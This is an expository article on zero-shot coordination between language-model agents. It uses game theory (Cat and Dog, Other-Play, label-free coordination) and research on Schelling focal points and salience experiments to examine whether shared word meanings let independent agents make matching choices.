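# Shared meaning as a means of coordination between language-model agents

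## Choosing the same option without prior agreement

In a coordination game, the players do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination fits. The standard example is traffic, where a country can drive on the left or on the right as long as all drivers do the same. Sometimes the players need to make different choices. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a video of two driverless Waymo cars that hesitate at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. One car has to go and the other has to wait, but either car could do either.

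Such games are easy for players who can talk first, but harder for players who must choose separately and without prior agreement. Agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, are increasingly in this position. For instance, some coding tools have agents from different providers work on the same code. These agents read a description of their task in words, and two agents that understand a word the same way might be able to use it to make matching choices. Whether this works depends on what each agent can expect of the other, and game theory can describe that dependence precisely.

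### Equilibrium and labels

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game in which two agents each pick a whole number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and win a prize only if their numbers match. Two players who choose at random have a 1 in 100 chance of winning. People often converge on 1, 50 or 100, which game theorists call focal points because they stand out for reasons other than payoff.

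Two options are enough to show the problem. Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow road. Each must swerve, and they pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Write 1 for a safe pass and 0 for a crash, with Alice's payoff before Bob's:

| | Bob swerves left | Bob swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Alice swerves right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

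A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Left-left is an equilibrium because if Alice alone switches to right, her payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the same holds for Bob. Right-right is an equilibrium for the same reason. Left-right is not, since either driver would gain by switching.

The equilibrium concept rules out the pairs of choices that lead to a crash, but it doesn't determine whether Alice and Bob should both swerve left or both swerve right. Alice should swerve left if Bob swerves left and right if he swerves right, and the same holds for Bob. Neither can choose on this basis, because each needs to know the other's choice first. In a third equilibrium, both toss a fair coin. If Bob swerves each way half the time, Alice gets 1/2 on average whatever she does, so she has nothing to gain by changing. This equilibrium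 treats left and right alike, but Alice and Bob crash in half of all meetings. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) describe games of this form, with two equilibria on the diagonal of the payoff matrix and zeros elsewhere, as ideal for studying how players select an equilibrium.

The numbers in the table are payoffs, and the words "left" and "right" are labels. A label is the name that a description of the game gives to an option, a signal or an observation. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the table would leave the payoffs unchanged. A renaming that leaves the payoffs unchanged is a symmetry of the game. Anyone who reasons from the payoffs alone has no grounds for preferring one of two options that a symmetry swaps.

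A language model needs a name for each option in order to pick one, so the options in a game it plays always have labels. Even plain numbers provide a cue, since "1" comes first. To create a game with several identical levers and no such cue, Hayler and colleagues had to give each player a private random renumbering, so that one player's lever 1 might be the other's lever 4.

### Signals and the game of Cat and Dog

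In the swerving game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In other games, one player often has information the other needs and can act in a way the other sees. A signal is an action that another player observes and may take as information. Players who use a signal have to interpret it the same way.

A small game called Cat and Dog isolates this problem. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, used it to test methods for training cooperative agents, and Hayler and colleagues later wrote it out in English for language models. Alice and Bob stand on opposite sides of a wall. On Alice's side there is a cat or a dog, at random, which only she can see. On Bob's side there is a light bulb, and Alice controls the switch. She moves first and does exactly one of these things:

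- end the game, for a payoff of 1;
- remove the wall, at a cost of 5, so that Bob sees the animal;
- turn the bulb on, for free;
- leave the bulb off, also for free.

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob then moves. He may stop, for a payoff of 0.5, or guess the animal, for 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. All payoffs are joint, so the players have no conflict of interest and Alice has no reason to mislead. Sensible play can end in these ways:

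| Alice | Bob | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| ends the game | does not move | 1 |
| removes the wall | names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| uses the bulb | stops | 0.5 |
| uses the bulb | guesses right | 10 |
| uses the bulb | guesses wrong | −10 |

Getting the best result requires using the bulb with a reading, which is a rule for what each signal (on or off) means. Two readings work. Either light on means cat and light off means dog, or the reverse. If Bob ignores the bulb and always guesses cat, he will be right half the time and average 0, which is worse than stopping.

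If Alice and Bob use the same reading, they score 10 every time, whichever reading it is. If they use opposite readings, Bob guesses wrong every time and they score −10. A table of these payoffs, with Alice's reading in the rows and Bob's in the columns, matches the swerving game except that the penalty for a mismatch is harsher. The game is also symmetric in the same way, because swapping the words "cat" and "dog" changes none of the payoffs.

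The swerving game lacks a safe option, a choice with a guaranteed but lower payoff that needs no shared interpretation. By contrast, removing the wall is safe because Bob can then see that the animal is a cat, regardless of what Alice had in mind. *Off-Belief Learning* uses the term "grounded" for such information, as opposed to what Bob could infer only by knowing Alice's code. The guarantee depends on Bob naming the animal he sees, but not on how he interprets light bulbs.

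### How likely a shared reading has to be

Alice can now weigh the bulb against the wall. Let p be the probability that Bob uses the same reading as she does. Write G for the payoff if the readings match, L for the payoff if they do not, and S for the payoff of the safe option. Relying on the reading gives G with probability p and L with probability 1 − p, so on average it gives

pG + (1 − p)L = L + p(G − L).

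This exceeds S exactly when

p > (S − L) / (G − L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For Alice, G is 10, L is −10 and S is 5, so it is (5 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.75. She should use the bulb only if she thinks Bob is more than 75 per cent likely to share her reading. If she has no idea and sets p to one half, the bulb is worth 0 on average, which is less than both the 5 from the wall and the 1 from ending the game at once.

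The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a wrong guess carried no penalty, L would be 0 and the break-even probability would fall to 5/10, or 0.5. If removing the wall reduced the payoff by only 1, S would rise to 9 and Alice would need to be 95 per cent sure. Guessing can therefore be reasonable in one version of the game and foolish in another, even with the same bulb and the same understanding of "on" and "off" on both sides.

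Bob's calculation differs from Alice's because, by the time he sees only a bulb, removing the wall is no longer an option. His safe option is to stop for 0.5. His break-even probability is (0.5 + 10) / 20 = 0.525, so he should guess even on quite weak evidence that he and Alice interpret the bulb the same way. Suppose both put the chance of a shared interpretation at 0.6. Alice should remove the wall, but if she has used the bulb anyway, Bob should guess.

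The formula assumes that Alice expects Bob to guess, but he may be more cautious and stop instead. If he stops with probability q, even a perfectly shared reading gives an expected payoff of only 10(1 − q) + 0.5q, which exceeds 5 only when q is below about 0.53. Alice therefore needs to judge both how Bob reads the bulb and whether he will trust his reading enough to act. Her own sense that "on" goes naturally with "cat" matters only as evidence about him.

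### Scoring an agent with itself and with others

Self-play scores an agent paired with its own counterpart, while cross-play scores it with an independently produced partner. The two scores can differ greatly, and the reason is easiest to see in agents that learn by trial and error.

During self-play training, a single learning process controls both players and adjusts them together. In Cat and Dog, chance might make "on" slightly more common with cats early in training. Bob's side then adapts to that, Alice's side adapts to Bob's, and the pair settles into a perfect code. Another training run may settle into the opposite code in the same way. When Hu and colleagues trained ten such agents separately and paired every Alice with every Bob, about half the pairings scored 10 and the rest −10. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the same problem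 in robots that learn through self-play which way to swerve. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

In more complex games, agents from separate training runs can lose more than half their score when they play together. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on interpreting hints. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that agents trained with a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 out of 25 when playing with themselves, and 2.52 when playing with agents from other runs of the same method.

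The problem remains even when most agents share a reading. Suppose 80 per cent of a population of agents read "on" as cat, the other 20 per cent read it as dog, and all of them always use the bulb. Every agent scores 10 in self-play. Two agents drawn at random share a reading with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they average 3.6 in cross-play, less than they would get by always removing the wall. The majority has to reach about 85 per cent before always using the bulb scores higher on average than always removing the wall.

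Playing well with strangers is a goal of its own, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Independently developed agents must coordinate the first time they meet, with no practice rounds together. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general method for building agents, but not on what to do in a particular game. Studies differ in how independent the partners are. Many pair agents from separate training runs of identical software, while *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) also pairs agents whose developers made different choices, such as the type of neural network.

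### Text agents and code agents

A language model can play the game from its rules, without training runs on it. Hayler and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. A text agent chooses one move each time it is asked, given the rules, its role ("You are Bob") and what it has observed so far, such as the bulb being on. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a program in advance, with one function for Alice and one for Bob. The program then plays without further help from the model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly has a model describe a strategy for games of cooperation and defection in plain language and then turn it into Python code.

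A self-play score means something different for code agents and text agents. A code agent writes both halves of its program at once, so it can make Bob's function decode whatever Alice's function sends. A perfect score therefore shows only that the program is consistent with itself. A text agent in self-play is one model answering two separate prompts, and it can fail because it may use a different interpretation when answering as Bob than it used as Alice.

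For cross-play, Hayler and colleagues have each pair of agents play with the roles of Alice and Bob assigned both ways, and average the two scores. With code agents, they can also pair two programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions. In Cat and Dog, code agents from five models averaged 9.75 in self-play, 2.41 with another program by the same model and −0.51 with programs by other models. The standard errors on the two cross-play figures, 2.40 and 1.04, are too large to rank them reliably, but both figures are well below the self-play score. The researchers had told the models in the prompts that their partners would be independently produced, and had asked them to play for the best score with such partners.

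Aharon and colleagues, on the other hand, credit language models with a "remarkable ability to coordinate without communication". Comparing the two results requires separating three questions about what goes into Alice's p and what she does with it. The first is whether a shared reading exists, meaning that enough of the agents she might meet would connect "on" with the same animal. The second is whether the agents can tell that it exists. If Alice wrongly puts p at one half, she does worse than she could by using the wall when the bulb would have worked, and she does much worse still if she is sure of a reading that only half her partners hold. The third is whether agents act on the reading consistently, from one occasion to the next and in either role. Bob may know what the bulb means, but Alice can't rely on him if he sometimes answers by a different rule.

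## The argument that labels cannot help

A well-known line of reasoning leads to the conclusion that Alice and Bob can get no help from words like "on" and "cat", however well they both know English. It has four steps:

1. Labels do not affect payoffs. Two cars that swerve to matching sides pass safely, whatever anyone calls those sides.
2. A rational player's choice depends only on the payoffs and on the player's information.
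3. If two options differ only in name, a rational player therefore has no reason to prefer either, and must treat them alike.
4. A player who has to pick one of them can treat them alike only by picking at random, with equal probabilities.

In the swerving game, this leaves the drivers with the coin toss. In Cat and Dog, by the same argument, Alice should remove the wall, because only the names could give a reason to prefer one reading of the bulb to its opposite.

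### Invariance under renaming

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built this equal treatment into their 1988 theory of selecting one equilibrium from several. Their solution is invariant to isomorphisms, as Treutlein and colleagues explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the players and options of one turns it into the other, with all payoffs intact. Invariance means that the same renaming must also turn the solution of the first game into the solution of the second.

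Swapping "left" and "right" leaves the swerving game unchanged, but it turns the solution "both swerve left" into "both swerve right". An invariant theory that recommended one would also have to recommend the other, so it could not select either. Of the game's three equilibria, only the one in which each player tosses a coin stays the same under the swap. Both swerving left is still a Nash equilibrium, so invariance is a requirement beyond equilibrium.

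The reason for the demand is easiest to see from an adviser's position. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagine a player who consults a game theorist about an unfamiliar game with four objects. If both players choose the same object, they get 12 each, and otherwise nothing. The consultant draws up a payoff table and calls the objects A, B, C and D. The other player's consultant may assign the same letters in a different order. The advice "choose A" is then worthless, because A means nothing outside the first consultant's notes. The only realistic advice is to choose each object with probability 1/4, for an average payoff of 3. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics link this to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probabilities to options that no information distinguishes.

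A difference in payoffs can single out an object for both consultants, which the letters could not do. Suppose a match on one of the objects gives each player x instead of 12. Both consultants can identify that object, whatever they call it. If both players choose it, they each get x. If they randomise among the other three, they match a third of the time and average 4. A third equilibrium, which mixes all four objects, always gives them less than either of these. The players therefore do best to choose the object with the different payoff whenever x is above 4, even though a match on any of the others would give them 12.

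It can take some care to establish that two options differ only in name. In another of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's examples, Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and each receives the number in the cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 7 |
| Middle | 10 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 10 |

The middle and bottom rows each pay 10 in one column and 0 in the other. Swapping these rows and then swapping the columns restores their payoffs but changes the top row from 6, 7 to 7, 6. The top row therefore distinguishes the columns, and the columns distinguish the other two rows. Alice and Bob could settle on bottom-right without using any names if both followed a rule such as "prefer the column where the top row pays more", but the rule does not follow from the payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a shared rule of this kind, one that isn't particular to the game at hand, a "meta-norm".

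### Players without common labels

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied what players can do about the problem if they meet repeatedly. Their players have no common labels, so at the start neither can single out an option in a way the other would recognise. But they see the results of each round, and once they have matched on an option, both can identify it and use the match as a precedent. In some examples, players choose inferior options early on in the hope of creating a useful precedent.

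Goyal and Janssen (1996) work through the strategies that result in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* Surprisingly, players coordinate faster with three options than with two. With three, both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they stay with that option. If they don't, both switch to the option neither chose, so they are certain to match by the second round. With two options, a mismatch leaves no unchosen option, so they have to keep randomising until they match, which takes two rounds on average.

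Goyal and Janssen object that these players still need something in common besides rationality. Once players with two options have matched, they can keep matching if both repeat their choices or both alternate between the options. Neither plan is better, and if Alice repeats while Bob alternates, they won't match in the next round. Similar ties arise with four options and with six or more.

Even "repeat" can be ambiguous if the players' languages divide up the options differently. Goyal and Janssen illustrate this with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose Alice always calls one option "top". Bob calls it "tottom" up to a certain round and "bop" afterwards, and he uses the two words in the opposite order for the other option. If they match in that round and each keeps using their own word, they choose different options in the next round, and each could accuse the other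 of switching. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some conventions have to exist before rational players can establish new ones.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues brought the assumption of no common labels into machine learning in 2020. They proposed Other-Play, a modification of self-play, as the general method for independent developers to agree on.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for everything it may have observed. Write π₁ for Alice's policy, π₂ for Bob's, and J(π₁, π₂) for their expected joint score. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that makes J(π₁, π₂) as large as possible. Other-Play instead maximises

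the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Here φ is a symmetry of the game chosen uniformly at random, and φ(π₂) is Bob's policy with the names exchanged according to φ. If φ swaps cat and dog, a Bob who would have guessed cat when the light is on guesses dog. Alice therefore trains with a partner who may hold any of the equivalent codes, so she can't benefit from a code that only one version of Bob understands. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random renaming of the game in every episode, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error from rewards).

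Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one. A match on any of nine levers pays 1, a match on the tenth pays 0.9, and a mismatch pays nothing. Exchanging the nine levers among themselves leaves the payoffs unchanged, while no symmetry moves the tenth. The expected scores are:

| Plan for both agents | Score in self-play | Score in Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
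| always pull one particular lever that pays 1 | 1 | 1/9, or about 0.11 |
| pull one of the nine at random | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| always pull the lever that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A self-play pair that has settled on lever 3 scores 1. In Other-Play, a random symmetry is equally likely to move the partner's choice to any of the nine levers that pay 1, so the agents match only one time in nine. If each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise one of the nine, the expected score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest when q is 1. Agents trained with Other-Play therefore pull the 0.9 lever, which self-play agents would never choose.

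Pulling the tenth lever would remain the best plan even if it paid much less, as long as it paid more than 1/9. Its payoff works like a name that both agents can read, as the payoff did for the object that paid x. But pulling this lever is a good idea only with a partner who reasons the same way. With a partner from self-play training it scores 0, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a population of such partners is to pick at random among the other nine levers.

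The same objective determines the choice in Cat and Dog. A random symmetry reverses Bob's reading half the time, so the chance of a shared reading is one half, which is too low for the bulb to score higher than the wall.

Hu and colleagues argue that if both developers use the same method, none would serve them better than Other-Play. Their proof assumes that there are no labels, so a training method cannot favour a policy over its relabelled versions and must produce all of them with equal probability. Other-Play picks the policy that does best when all its relabelled versions are equally likely.

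Other-Play is limited in practice because it requires the game's symmetries in advance, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) removes this requirement and uses a larger group of symmetries. Hu and colleagues introduced off-belief learning in 2021. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy, such as random play, had produced them, while expecting both players to act well from then on. When the fixed policy is random play, Bob infers nothing from the bulb and Alice removes the wall. Separate training runs should then arrive at the same policy without a list of symmetries.

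Agents lose less by ignoring conventions in games with a richer structure. In Hanabi, agents trained with off-belief learning scored 20.92 out of 25 without relying on any conventions. Hayler and colleagues say the best zero-shot methods score above 24, citing *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), which links more random policies to equal treatment of symmetric options.

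### The label-free coordination problem

Treutlein and colleagues made Hu and colleagues' informal idea of "no labels" precise by describing a game between developers. Each developer receives a copy of the same cooperative game, with random numbers as names for the situations, actions and observations. Each trains a team on that copy and keeps one agent. The agents then play together in the original game, with the random numbers removed. The label-free coordination problem is to find the training algorithm that gives the highest average score when every developer uses it.

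Other-Play does not always solve this problem. In one counterexample, two agents each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds, scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. After the first round, each sees what the other chose. They have to choose randomly in the first round, so their expected score for it is 0. After a mismatch they choose randomly again. After a match they can secure another, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Each plan has an expected total of 0.5, so the two tie under Other-Play. If one agent repeats and the other switches, the expected total is −0.5. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with Other-Play, both plans emerged equally often. Goyal and Janssen had found the same tie in Crawford and Haller's theory 25 years earlier.

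Treutlein and colleagues repair Other-Play with a tie-breaking function, which ranks the equally good plans without using labels. Their function feeds records of play through a neural network with fixed random weights. The network turns each record into a number, and the developer keeps the plan whose records have the highest average. They prove that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking solves the label-free problem. But all the developers need to use the same network, and the choice of plan is as arbitrary as a choice between left and right.

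They therefore conclude that the label-free problem fails to capture what zero-shot coordination was meant to achieve. They would rather let developers share general ideas about training, but not details such as code or random seeds. A general preference for simplicity, for example, might lead every developer to choose "repeat". So even without labels, the agents need a similar sense of which plan is the natural one.

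### Testing the steps

Step 1 is true by definition, since a label is not a payoff, but it concerns only the payoffs in the table. Alice has to choose by expected payoff, which also depends on what Bob will do. If she believes that 70 per cent of drivers in her situation swerve left, swerving left is worth 0.7 to her and swerving right 0.3. The table is still symmetric, and those drivers may be responding only to the word "left".

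Step 2 is harder to assess because "information" can mean two things. If it includes the fact that Bob sees the same words, along with whatever Alice knows about how such players respond to them, step 2 is difficult to dispute. But step 3 no longer follows, because Alice may have a reason to prefer one of two options that differ only in name. If "information" excludes the words, step 3 follows, but Alice has to ignore evidence about Bob that could raise both their scores. Rationality does not seem to require that, and Schelling, in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, denied that rational expectations could justify symmetry even in bargaining.

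Equal treatment is reasonable for options that the players cannot tell apart. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics keep it as an axiom but apply it only after taking account of every feature that both players can observe, so labels can still help. If three of the four objects that pay 12 each have the same shape and the fourth has a different one, both players can identify the fourth, even if they have never seen either shape before. If both choose it, they get 12 instead of an average of 3.

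Suppose that two objects have one shape and two have another, so counting no longer singles anything out. Players who share a ranking of the shapes can both choose from the higher-ranked pair, where they match half the time and average 6. Players without such a ranking must again choose among all four. Labels by themselves therefore add solutions rather than narrow them down, since every distinction the players can draw makes more plans available. The players still need a common way to choose among those plans.

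In some situations, players share no labels. It is a separate and contested claim about reason that labels are irrelevant to rational choice even when players share them. The research on Other-Play needs only the first claim. Hu and colleagues describe their setting as a special form of tacit coordination with "no shared exogenous features", and Treutlein and colleagues say that they deliberately leave aside social norms and the meanings of options. Crawford and Haller also assume that their players lack common labels. Harsanyi and Selten's requirement goes further because it applies to every game, including one in which both drivers know which side is the left.

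### When language models have common labels

The assumption that players share no labels often fails for language models. Agents like those Hu and colleagues trained can receive their options as bare numbers, and two developers may number the same action differently, for example as 3 and 7. But two language models given the same description of Cat and Dog share the words "cat", "dog", "on" and "off", which appear many times in their training data. Hayler and colleagues therefore treat the meaning of the description as an additional basis for coordination, one that was difficult to exploit with earlier learning methods.

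The assumption can still hold for language models when the numbering is scrambled, as in the game with identical levers that each player sees in a private order. It can also hold when developers describe the same thing in different words. If one developer describes a light as "on" or "off" and another describes it as "red" or "blue", the second agent cannot use a rule that begins with "on".

Translation into another language does less damage, because "Katze" still means cat and a reading based on meaning can survive. It may still disrupt a reading based on spelling. Cat comes before dog in the alphabet, but Hayler and colleagues point out that the German order is the reverse, with Hund before Katze. Players may also share only part of a language. *Coordination and learning with a partial language* (2000) shows that common knowledge of some structure can support new uses of language, even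 where players may have started with no common language.

Alice also has to judge whether Bob has the same description as she does. Suppose she puts the probability of this at s. Suppose also that they would be certain to share a reading if they had the same description, and that otherwise Bob would be equally likely to have either reading. The chance that they share a reading is then s + (1 − s)/2, which exceeds her break-even probability of 0.75 when s is above 0.5. So if Bob is sure to guess, she should use the bulb whenever she thinks they more likely than not have the same description.

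However, it is a strong assumption that a common description guarantees a common reading. Aharon and colleagues represent salience as a function that scores how much each equilibrium stands out to a player. They note that guaranteeing a unique focal point requires assuming that the players share a salience function and conventions for breaking ties.

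## Focal points and salience

People often share a sense of which solution stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he reported people's answers to informal questions. In the best known question, two strangers have to meet in New York City but cannot communicate to agree on a time or place. The most common answer among the students Schelling asked was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library or a bar would work just as well if both strangers went there, but the terminal was a traditional meeting place, so the students could expect other people to think of it too.

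A focal point, in Schelling's terminology, is a solution that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. A solution is salient to a player if it stands out to them for any reason. In Schelling's account, each player looks for a clue to "what the other expects him to be expected to do". Even if Alice likes Grand Central, she has to think that Bob will go there, which depends on whether he thinks that she will. A clue works only if both players recognise it, so focal points vary with the time, the place and the players.

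In another of Schelling's questions, two people each claim part of $100, and both get what they claimed as long as the claims add up to no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, although claims of $60 and $40 are also an equilibrium. This result is weaker evidence that labels matter than the answers to the meeting-place question. The equal split is the only full division of the money that treats the two players alike, so a theory such as Harsanyi and Selten's could select it without using labels. In the meeting-place question, the payoffs are the same whether the two people meet at Grand Central or the library.

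### Three kinds of salience

Suppose Alice and Bob win a prize if they name the same day of the year. The first day that comes to Alice's mind may be her birthday. An option has primary salience for a player who would pick it with nothing at stake. Naming her birthday won't help Alice match Bob, because he is a stranger and doesn't know when it is.

Alice might instead ask herself which day would come to Bob's mind, and guess Christmas Day. An option has secondary salience for her if she expects it to have primary salience for Bob.

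Alice could instead look for a rule that would lead both players to the same day if they followed it. "Name the first day of the year" gives 1 January, even if Alice doubts that many people would think of that day spontaneously. "Name your birthday" is just as easy to follow but sends the two players to different days. An option has Schelling salience if both players would arrive at it by following the same rule.

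Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, drew these distinctions and tested Schelling's idea under controlled conditions, with money at stake. All three kinds of salience may point to the same option, as they probably did for many of Schelling's students. To separate them, experimenters give people different instructions about the same options:

- pick: choose any option, with no reward for matching anyone;
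- guess: earn money by correctly guessing what another person picked;
- coordinate: earn money if you and another person choose the same option.

The options people pick when they have no need to coordinate measure primary salience, and their guesses about what others will pick measure secondary salience. People who are trying to coordinate may be following secondary salience if their choices resemble those guesses, but they are probably using a rule if they converge on an option that few people guess.

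### The coordination index

The number of pairs that happen to match in an experiment depends partly on who met whom. Researchers therefore calculate the chance that two different players, drawn at random from the whole group, made the same choice. If mⱼ of the n players chose option j, this chance is

the sum over all options of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1), divided by n(n − 1).

The coordination index is the probability that two different players, drawn at random, chose the same option. Suppose ten players choose among four options and split 7-1-1-1. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and then a second player. In 7 × 6 = 42 of these, both players chose the popular option. The other three players match nobody, so the index is 42/90, or 0.47.

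An index of 0.47 would be poor with two options and good with ten. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 2010) therefore normalises the index by multiplying it by the number of options. In the example, this gives 4 × 42/90 = 1.87. Random choice gives about 1 however many options there are, and complete agreement gives the number of options, which is 4 here.

The index measures concentration, so it can be high even when two focal points compete. If the ten players split 5-5-0-0, the normalised index is 4 × 40/90, or 1.78. That is almost as high as for the 7-1-1-1 split, but a newcomer to the group would have no way to decide between the two popular options. Examining what people chose, as well as the index, is therefore useful.

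### Does salience give a reason to act?

People may choose a salient option without having a good reason to. In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that salience alone does not give rational players a reason to choose it. Suppose Alice and Bob must both say "heads" or both say "tails", and both know that "heads" stands out to them both. Alice has a reason to say "heads" only if she expects Bob to say it, and Bob has a reason only if he expects Alice to. Because each expectation depends on the other, neither player has a reason to say "heads" in the first place. The same reasoning would support "tails" equally well.

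If Bob tends to say what stands out, Alice has a reason to say "heads". That reason depends on a fact about Bob's psychology, and salience and rationality would not be enough without it.

Level-k theory builds on this tendency. It starts with a level-0 player, who picks without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player assumes that the partner is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that the partner is at level 1, and so on. (Cognitive hierarchy theories are similar, but let players expect a mixture of lower levels.) Suppose Alice is at level 1 and thinks that 60 per cent of level-0 players would say "heads", so she says "heads". If Bob is at level 2 and knows what Alice believes, he is certain that she will say "heads" and says it too, so they match even though the level-0 tendency is weak.

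The chain of expectations now ends with a level-0 player, who has no expectations. Such players need not exist. Bodoff (2020), in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, assumes that they are absent from the population and matter only because other players imagine them. But the theory helps Alice and Bob only if they imagine similar level-0 players. If Alice thinks an unthinking person would say "heads" and Bob thinks "tails", reasoning carefully from there won't lead them to the same answer.

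In team reasoning, Alice asks "What should we do?" rather than what she should do given what Bob will do. She looks for the rule that would serve them best if they both followed it, and then does her part. She can do this without first predicting Bob's choice, so she avoids Gilbert's circle. But she relies on Bob to reason as a member of the same team and to find the same rule. If she doubts either, she has to estimate how likely it is, much as she had to estimate the chance of a shared reading in Cat and Dog.

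Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory adds an account of how players describe their options to themselves. Suppose they have to choose the same square from three blue ones and a red one. A player who notices the colours can consider these plans:

| Plan for both players | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| choose the red square | 1 |
| choose a blue square at random | 1/3 |
| choose any square at random | 1/4 |

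Once the players see the game this way, they can choose the red square because it is part of the plan with the highest expected payoff. Players can choose the oddly shaped object in Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics's example for a similar reason. Bacharach combines this with team reasoning, in which each player carries out their part of the best plan. Gilbert could still ask why Alice should expect Bob to do his part, or even to notice the colours. But the theory explains why a description that both players use can turn a tie into a clear choice.

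### Evidence for the competing accounts

If people reason level by level, those trying to coordinate should choose roughly what guessers guess. Team reasoners might choose an option that hardly anyone would guess, as long as a good rule singles it out. Bardsley and colleagues tested this with lists that included an obscure option among famous ones.

Bardsley and colleagues' Dutch participants chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, of which only Mannheim isn't a capital. Only 17 per cent of guessers named Mannheim, but 44 per cent of those trying to coordinate did, which fits team reasoning. The English participants chose from Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Paris was named by 51 per cent of guessers and 61 per cent of coordinators, while Calais, the only non-capital, didn't attract coordinators as Mannheim had. This fits level-by-level reasoning better. The two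 groups had different lists, so the contrast may have nothing to do with nationality. Bardsley and colleagues were impressed that most people within each group had settled on the same way of reasoning, which neither theory explains.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, were less impressed. They varied how famous the options were while keeping one of them different in kind. Students in San Diego saw the names of two American presidents and a Chinese city, and earned $5 if they and a partner chose the same one. The names were on cards that each student shuffled, so the order gave no clue. Other students picked and then guessed. In a fourth task, a further group earned money for agreeing with each other, and with an earlier participant, on which option was different from the rest. The table gives the percentage who chose the city:

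| Options | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |

With two obscure presidents and Tianjin, coordinators chose the city more often than guessers did, and their normalised index was 1.41. With three famous names, the index fell to 0.98, no better than random choice. Nearly everyone could identify Shanghai as the odd one out when asked to, and a rule of choosing the city would have produced a match every time, but most students didn't use it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options lead people to think about what others would pick, even when this doesn't help them match. In the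 last row, Shanghai is both the famous option and the different one, so the result doesn't distinguish between the theories.

A second experiment used photographs of three women and a man. When all four people were unknown, 57 per cent of coordinators chose the man. When all four were celebrities, 35 per cent did, compared with 6 per cent of guessers, so some coordinators were using the difference in sex even among celebrities. With an unknown man and three famous women, 25 per cent of coordinators chose the man, the rate expected from random choice. This last result is hard to explain with Bacharach's theory. If both players follow the plan "choose the man", they are certain to match, whereas if both follow "choose a famous woman", they match only a third of the time, so players who notice both plans should choose the man.

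Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) compared coordination games, games in which both players win by choosing differently, and hide-and-seek, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid a match. They found that level-k theory could not explain behaviour in all three if the imagined level-0 player behaved the same way in each. If theorists can choose a new level-0 player for each game, they can fit the theory to many results after the fact.

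In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) had people write down their reasoning instead of inferring it from their choices, as in the experiments described so far. They put 142 students into teams of two, and each team tried to match another team. Every student sent their teammate a suggested choice and an explanation. A computer then chose one of the teammates' final decisions at random, which gave students a financial incentive to write persuasive explanations. Research assistants classified 851 messages.

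In 209 of these, the student tried to use labels to find a common option, mostly in games where all matches paid both sides equally. One recommended a slice of a pie chart because its unique colour "attracts attention easily". In these games, students rarely considered what the others might think they were thinking. This supports team reasoning, if that means looking for a rule that both sides could follow. But van Elten and Penczynski found at most two messages in which a student moved from asking what "they" should do to what "we" should do, so few students seem to have identified with the other team in the way Bacharach described.

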